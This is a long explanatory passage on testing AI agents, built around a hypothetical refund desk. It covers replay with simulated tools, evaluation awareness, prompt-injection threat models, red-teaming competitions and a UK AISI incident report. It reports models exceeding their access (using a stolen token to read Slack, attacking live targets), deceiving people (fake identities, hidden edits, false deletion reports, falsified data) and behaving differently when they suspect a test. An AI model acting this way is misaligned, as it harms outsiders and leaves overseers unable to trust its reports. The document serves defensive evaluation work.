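Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. Suppose the old refund agent looked up an order in February and the new one tries to refund it in March. The order record has changed, and if the payment tool is live, the customer receives a second refund. OpenAI had the same difficulty with Codex, its coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. Restoring everything to its earlier state is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

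Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. On its own, a model would have to invent the contents of files it had never seen, so the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command gets the same response, including any failure of the network
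- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands for real
- a searchable database of past commands and responses from other tasks
- access to some online services, limited to reading

The experiment used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last stage of each task with simulated tools. Another model, acting as judge, then saw the shared beginning of a task, followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real ending.

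The realism score is the share of cases in which the judge mistakes the simulated ending for the real one. A score of 50% means that this judge cannot tell the endings apart, because guessing would make it wrong half the time. Without the extra help, the score was 11.6%, so the judge was right almost nine times out of ten. With all four kinds of help, the score rose to 49.5%.

A different judge might notice something this one missed. Over eight rounds, the researchers alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, which made the judge harder to fool but also fitted the simulator to that judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the score was about 42%.

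A convincing response can also be wrong. A model playing the retailer's payment tool might reject the second half of a split refund, which the real tool would allow, with an error message so plausible that no judge would object. Access to the original record doesn't help here either, because the record is least useful when the new model does something the old one never tried.

Comparing rates of misbehavior in simulation and real use gives better evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious overreach than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

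The method has since become a regular part of OpenAI's releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both redid the end of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice, and the model extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nobody had written a test about duplicate notifications, and the best argument for replaying ordinary work is that it finds such cases.

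### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. A government institute or a university that wants to check its forecasts needs another source, and Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their anonymised conversations be published. Three newer models each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

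The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the conversations were about two years old and anyone can download them.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give a fuller account that covers five models and includes some less favourable figures. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was below about 11, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones but little more. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations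 have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting an uncertain answer as certain. This makes sense because the evidence that a model had doubts is often only in its reasoning.

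Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which cannot share their private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and their rankings in the two tests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

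Sheahan and Carroll leave open what that agreement means. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case neither method would help a buyer much in judging rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

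For a retailer about to launch its first agent, old email exchanges between its customers and clerks would be a better source of prefixes than WildChat. WildChat has no order database or refund policy, and few of its users were seeking refunds.

### Recognising a test

Another possible advantage of replay is that the new model may not realise it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is in a test, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves. If the refund agent asks for approval only when it suspects a test, its simulated month will look better than its first live one.

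Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work.

| | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
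|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across the traditional tests, including two private ones, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from users trying out the model or doing homework.

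The first column shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which differs from what it notices while working. It labelled nearly every AIME transcript a test, but its reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring in only 1.46% of them. The closeness of 5.38% and 5.12% is the more important result. The detector could not reliably separate replayed conversations from real ones, although it separated both from ordinary tests almost perfectly.

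This was the easiest case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, the new model continues from an older model's replies and might notice that they don't read like its own.

The figures for coding agents are less reassuring. When GPT-6 Astra redid the 54,218 coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI notes that the comparison with the original work is unfair because several models produced that work, and it prefers to rely on its realism score. It also found that metagaming was almost equally common in replayed and real tasks.

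Astra may think about tests more often than other models do, even in real work, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it does so there. The realism score can't replace that figure because it measures whether a judge can spot the simulation, not whether Astra suspects one. In a more useful check, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain its better result, though unstated awareness still could.

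### How awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for treating recognition, mention and behaviour as separate, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different ones.

Several experiments show that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept inside a model by altering its internal activity while it runs, a method called steering. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Steering can have side effects,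 which may account for some of the extra misbehaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) also changed models' behaviour by steering their awareness, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. The same paper cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who changed how often a model took covert actions by adding thoughts about testing to its reasoning or removing them.

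Other studies found little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) also inserted such thoughts into the reasoning of open-weight models, and compared runs where the thoughts occurred naturally with runs where they did not. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on the models' answers. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) looked for models that comply more with requests when they believe someone is observing them, and found a difference above 1% in only five of 25, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

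The results may be mixed partly because a model can take "this is a test" to mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides Qwen3-32B's statements about being tested into two kinds. The model went along with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A study that combines the two kinds could easily find an average effect near zero, even if each kind has a large effect.

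At the refund desk, an agent that suspects a test might approve doubtful claims to finish more of them if it thinks the test measures efficiency, or send every claim to a clerk if it thinks the test measures honesty. The retailer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low.

Awareness can even make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated hacking exercise that seemed to give it internet access by accident. The system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. All of the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted errors in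 the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described part of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped, so a model's stated belief that nobody can get hurt offers little reassurance.

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either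 direction.

Models have become more likely to say they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes a similar trend among openly available models. The company Goodfire and the UK institute found that this stated awareness inflates those models' measured safety.

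Counting such statements will not be enough if models stop making them. The first of those two overviews reports that Claude Mythos has behaved as though it recognised a test when its reasoning showed no trace of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how people design safety tests. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Developers train models on much of the internet, where real documents of that kind are common.

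*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, among the openly available models it examined, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings were. In a simulated organisation, adding a hundred convincing emails to the refund desk may therefore reduce awareness less than removing an absurd request, such as one customer returning forty televisions on the day the supervisor leaves. Removing instructions that prompted the models to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated stated awareness, even in capable models.

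### Uses and users missing from the records

Real prefixes make very plausible tasks, but they contain only what people asked of the old system. If the new refund agent can also book a courier, no customer in the records will have asked it to. Williams and colleagues studied fairly similar models in one series, and they warn that their results are not evidence that replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Replay also reproduces the gaps in the records. Their study left out conversations with attached files, and a refund desk test that did the same would miss the photographs customers regularly send.

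Replay also can't continue past the new agent's first reply. If the new agent offers store credit where the old one offered cash, the recorded customer's next message no longer fits, and the retailer can't tell how the customer would have reacted. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but they were estimating how often single replies contain misbehaviour. To follow a claim to its end, the retailer would need a simulated customer, which would introduce the biases already described.

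Replayed conversations are also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but this fails if no recorded conversation could trigger the disaster.

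The retailer would have fewer records. At 10,000 requests a month, calculator hacking at GPT-5.4's real rate would appear in only three or four replies a month, and a forecast based on so few cases would be very rough.

Fraud is even harder to find in the records. Last year's fraudsters wrote their messages to fool the agent then in use, and many gave up when it refused them. Replaying those messages shows how the new agent would answer them, but not what a fraudster would try after reading the answer.

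## Security testing with an active attacker

A fraudster reads each of the agent's answers and tries again, so a security test needs an attacker who does the same. The agent's average performance is a poor predictor of whether the fraudster will eventually succeed. Suppose the agent decides 98% of ordinary claims correctly but accepts one kind of forged delivery note. If twenty accounts each submit ten $200 claims with such a note, the retailer loses $40,000, but the agent's accuracy for the month falls by only about two percentage points.

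### A threat model for the refund desk

A threat model states who the attackers are, what they can reach and what they want. Testers need to write it before the test, because a claim that the agent resisted every attack means little if nobody knows what the attackers could do. The refund agent faces at least these two:

| | Dishonest customer | Dishonest courier employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Refunds of up to $200 for goods never returned | Other customers' order histories |
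| Can reach | The chat, and any photograph or document attached to a claim | The comments field in delivery records |
| Knows | The published refund policy and every reply from the agent | The format of the records, but not the agent's replies |
| Cannot reach | The payment tool, the agent's instructions or the clerks' accounts | Any of those, or the chat |
| Can try | About fifty times a month, from several accounts | Hundreds of times, once for each parcel |
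| Succeeds if | The retailer pays without a valid return | The agent sends an order history to anyone but its owner |

A test that attacks only through the chat would miss the courier employee, who never talks to the agent. An instruction planted in a delivery record is a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI system reads to make the system act against its operator's wishes. The customer can also hide one in an attached document. The test leaves out a thief with a clerk's password, as the table shows, because the thief has no need to fool the agent. The retailer has to guard against that threat with ordinary security measures.

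### What testers measure

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Task success under attack is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes while an attack is present. Testers need both, because an agent may ignore an instruction planted in an honest customer's delivery record and still fail to pay the refund. A defence can also damage ordinary work when nobody is attacking:

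cost of a defence = task success without it − task success with it

Suppose testers send the agent 200 honest claims and 100 attacks. It handles 180 of the claims correctly and falls for 12 of the attacks. The testers then add a filter that blocks suspicious documents, and the agent falls for only 2 attacks but handles only 150 claims correctly. The filter has cut the attack success rate from 12% to 2%, but it has also cut the share of honest claims handled correctly from 90% to 75%. At 10,000 honest claims a month, the clerks would have 1,500 more to decide or correct.

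An average success rate across different attacks can hide the most serious ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gives an average success rate of 57% for five attack goals. These ranged from making the agent send a harmless email to a stranger to making it copy and delete the user's files and send a ransom demand. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was serious and often succeeded. The retailer should likewise report wrong $20 refunds separately from leaked order histories.

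### Trying again

An attacker who fails can usually make another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that the agent resists all k attempts, which makes it the security counterpart of τ-bench's pass^k. At p = 5%, a supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent resists 95% of attacks, but the chance of at least one success is about 40% over ten attempts and about 92% over fifty. The dishonest customer with fifty attempts a month would therefore very likely get paid. Even at p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success over fifty attempts is about 22%.

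Real attempts are rarely independent. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks probably work nearly every time, while others hardly ever do. In an extreme case, three attacks that work 95% of the time and two that never work would also average 57%, but 25 attempts would raise that average only to 60%.

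The formula can also understate the danger. An attacker learns from refusals, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Defenders can respond too, for example by locking an account after three refused claims. At p = 5%, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 14% of the time, but the customer in the threat model has several accounts. The formula is useful as a warning about single-attempt scores, but to estimate the actual risk, the retailer should give its testers as many attempts and accounts as the threat model allows and count how many testers get a claim paid.

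### Fixed attacks and human attackers

Starting with a fixed suite of attacks takes the least effort. AgentDojo, which researchers led by ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, became the most widely used suite for agents. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, but the material it must read contains an instruction to do something else. Testers can rerun the suite whenever the model changes to see whether an old weakness has come back.

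Developers can prepare for attacks they have already seen, so a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to new ones. When CAISI used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others it had set aside, where the success rate was 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target company.

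The same model looked about seven times safer when the testers relied on old attacks, though the 81% figure shouldn't be used to judge a current model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 12 published defences. Most had originally reported attack success near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A good result on a fixed suite therefore shows only that the agent resists the attacks in that suite, though a bad result is still a good reason to delay a launch.

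### Public competitions

Few companies employ many people who are good at attacking AI, but a public competition attracts such people with prizes. The AI security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions for attacking agents, with support from the UK institute and several AI labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the one held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a follow-up.

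| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attack route | Chat or material the agent reads | Only material the agent reads |

In the 2025 competition, participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools and tried to make them leak data, take forbidden actions or break other rules. They succeeded against every model on every type of violation. Attacks made directly in the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while attacks hidden in other material succeeded 27.1% of the time. The higher rate is a concern for the refund desk, where the work includes reading customers' documents.

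The overall attack success rate was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The organisers presumably divided by user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts. Comparing two attack success rates therefore requires knowing what counted as an attempt in each.

An attacker who starts with a collection of successful attacks has a large advantage over one who starts from nothing. The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks that had worked and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per type of violation, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attacks per type, most models broke the rules on nearly all of the types.

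In most scenarios, the follow-up added the rule that an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. The rule matters to any company that relies on people to check an agent's work. At the refund desk, for example, an agent could pay a false claim and then write an ordinary-looking summary, and a clerk who read only the summaries would approve the payment.

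Attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, but the distribution of successes is still useful to testers. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios in the main results, and succeeded in only 13 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each with the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that the model was close to safe in some scenarios and considerably weaker than its average in others. The retailer would need to know which kind its own refund desk resembles.

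Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Their threat model favors the attacker, who controls part of one email, file or web page but can read the whole conversation beforehand and knows exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess these things. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and an expert could do better. Four of the five most widely applicable families of attack each came from a single participant. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so the relevant rate for an attacker who has already found a weakness is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

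Many attacks also worked on more than one model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. If the retailer has a second model check the refund agent's payments, it should therefore not assume that the two models will make different mistakes. It can test this by sending the checker the same attacks that fooled the agent.

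A buyer can't infer security from general ability either. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science benchmark was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small group. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the sharp differences between models and recommends competitions as a source of new attacks, now that models increasingly resist the known ones. However, the competitions did not test the retailer's payment tool or its clerks, because participants attacked Gray Swan's own scenarios.

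### Agents among people who want to break them

The follow-up competition limited every attack to a single turn. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to make six agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 as their model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and ran continuously on its own isolated machine, with an email account and access to a chat server that it shared with people and other agents.

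The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email that contained it. A rule against revealing sensitive information offers little protection if the agent applies it only when a request names that information.

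In another case, an agent tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own email setup. It reported deleting the secret, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Several agents made similar false reports. Testers therefore have to check the mailbox or payment records themselves, just as they do when scoring an ordinary simulated month.

Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often agents fail. They reasoned that a single counterexample proves a vulnerability exists, whereas proving that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. That reasoning is sound, but without failure rates, readers can't use the results to determine whether Kimi K2.5 was safer than Claude Opus 4.6 or whether a later repair reduced the risk. Some attacks failed, including requests to forge emails.

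The agents had unusually broad access, with unrestricted use of the command line and no limits on their tools. A retailer that grants its agent only four or five actions would rule out many of these cases. The failures most relevant to the refund agent are those in which an agent misjudged who had authority over it, because the refund agent also takes requests from strangers and has to decide whose instructions to follow. A customer who claims to be a supervisor would make a simple first test.

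### Defences that stop the work

The simplest way to secure the refund agent is to have it refuse every claim. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether published defences come too close to refusing everything. It combines 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases.

*AgentDyn* argues that AgentDojo makes defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its original plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence loses little by ignoring every third-party instruction. In *AgentDyn*, every task requires a change of plan and includes at least one instruction the agent should follow, such as a shop's request to enter a code it has just emailed. Similarly, an agent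 handling refunds might find a warehouse note asking it to wait for an inspection, and a defence that ignores all instructions in the records would ignore that one too.

The table gives results for some of the ten defences, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Defence | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
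| PromptGuard2, which filters suspicious text | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which sets limits from an initial plan and checks later changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL was almost completely secure on AgentDojo and still let the agent do useful work. On *AgentDyn* it stopped every attack, but the agent failed every task. PromptGuard2 did not seem to hinder the agent's work until an attack began. It discards a whole document when it detects an injection, so the agent also loses whatever it needed from that document. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the refund desk could exploit this by planting suspicious text in honest customers' records.

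Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, probably offered the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 55% of the tasks without an attacker, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with only 1.9% on AgentDojo. Longer tasks were much harder for an agent under attack. With no defence, GPT-4o's task success fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks of more than ten steps, which is another reason to distrust results from short tasks.

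The security results are less useful than the results about lost work. Li and colleagues describe their attacks as "relatively weak against the latest frontier models". With no added defence, even the attacks adapted to each scenario succeeded only 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not enough to conclude that a retailer needs no defence, because CAISI's red team has shown how quickly a low rate can rise.

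The researchers also removed a safeguard from the test. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. This made the agents easier to compare, but staff at a real refund desk might want the agent to ask, and it might complete some of the lost work if a clerk could answer. Hao Li also led the work on DRIFT, one of the stronger defences in the table, but the low scores of so many defences are still credible because two of them, DRIFT and the filter PIGuard, were Li's own.

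### Faults in the security test

A security test can itself be insecure. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) divides the faults in security benchmarks into three classes. It focuses mainly on tests of agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, and illustrates the problems with BrokenBench, an invented benchmark in which an agent inspects programs inside isolated containers while the answers are kept outside.

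*Benchmark vulnerabilities* let an agent get a high score without doing the task. In BrokenBench, an agent escapes its container and copies the answers. This may be easier than the task for an agent skilled at hacking, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in several well-known benchmarks. They recommend stronger isolation and canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to encounter. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the score is invalid. They also suggest first having another agent attack the test environment on a budget of, say, $10,000. If it can't break in, the results deserve more trust.

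*Temporal staleness* occurs when a benchmark becomes outdated. BrokenBench's flaws date from 2024, and by 2026 public write-ups explain most of them, so a newer model may have memorized the answers. The benchmark also contains no new kinds of flaw. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They would keep some tasks fixed to allow comparison over time and regularly replace the rest.

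*Runtime uncertainty* comes from what happens during the run. An agent may behave differently on each attempt, write faulty code or look up the answer online. In BrokenBench, an agent's own testing program crashes, and the scoring program counts the crash as a flaw found in the target. The remedies are to repeat each run, report the worst result and the spread as well as the average, and record from outside which tools and files the agent used.

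All three problems can affect a test of the refund desk. The agent might be able to read a database column that marks which claims are fraudulent, which a canary customer record would reveal. The scams used in the test might date from last Christmas. And refusing a forged delivery note in one run doesn't show that the agent will refuse the same note tomorrow.

### How banks test their defences

Banks have a more developed practice, which tests the whole organisation. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets it out. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected firms to take such tests at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers, for example, the most important banks, as well as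 payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified.

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system. A threat-led test simulates a targeted attack on the whole firm, including its staff. First, an outside provider spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on which criminals or states might attack the bank, how they work and what they could learn about it. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, and at most one may depart from known threats. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information.

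Testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team and a few others know about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next line of defence. Afterwards, testers and defenders replay the attack together. The test isn't pass-or-fail, because its aim is to find and repair weaknesses.

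Live testing can crash systems or expose data, so the control team has to assess the risks beforehand and keep reviewing them. The testers must remove any software they installed and securely delete stolen passwords. They may not disclose the results without permission. Gray Swan similarly limited disclosure after its follow-up competition, publishing only 95 attacks, all against Qwen. None of these had worked on a closed model. It gave each participating lab the attacks on that lab's models and the UK and US government institutes the full set.

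Much of this would suit the refund desk. The retailer's fraud team already knows which scams are common and can use them to write the scenarios. The leg-up is even more useful for AI than for banks, because testers can assume they have already fooled the model, take control of the agent's actions and see what happens next. If the payment tool still blocks payments of more than $200 on one claim, and the agent's account cannot open other customers' orders, a successful injection will do limited damage. If the agent can split a payment to get around the limit, as in the simulated month, the retailer has found a problem that changing the model will not fix.

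Secrecy would matter here too, because both the clerks and the model may behave differently if they recognise a test. The control team could mix a few false claims into an ordinary week without telling the clerks, using accounts it controls and payments it can recover. It would have to keep the attacks away from real customers' records and outside companies. Most of the testing can take place in the copied system.

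The three-year interval is too long for the retailer, because its supplier may replace the model several times a year. Repairs are also less certain than in conventional software, where a corrected permission setting will block the same request every time. A retrained model may still obey a planted instruction once in twenty attempts. The retailer could run its fixed suite after every change of model, repeating each attack many times. It could also bring in human attackers before launch and whenever the agent gets a new tool or a higher payout limit.

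## Keeping a realistic test from harming outsiders

Keeping a test away from real customers and outside companies usually makes it less realistic. A test on live systems, among people who don't know about it, would best predict how an agent will behave in service, but every failure would affect real people or companies. If the refund agent uses the live payment tool during its test month, a wrong payment costs the retailer money, which is a risk the retailer can choose to take. But if the agent uses the live mail server, it may send one customer's address to another without either having agreed to that risk.

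### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that one of its tests had reached outsiders. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. An agent had to solve a challenge on one of the ranges, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute made 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

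In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also tried to send harmful files to real people and to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find them.

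According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These are poor estimates of how often each model would overstep by itself, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Testers can clear such traces between runs only if they use a closed copy instead of the live internet.

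The test's design made much of this possible. To measure the most that the models could do, the institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

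The unauthorised activity began on July 25. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test itself as it ran, and the institute's general security monitoring didn't detect the activity until the morning of July 28, when data was leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert might have come even later if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

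UK AISI warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In August it also could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was still in an exercise.

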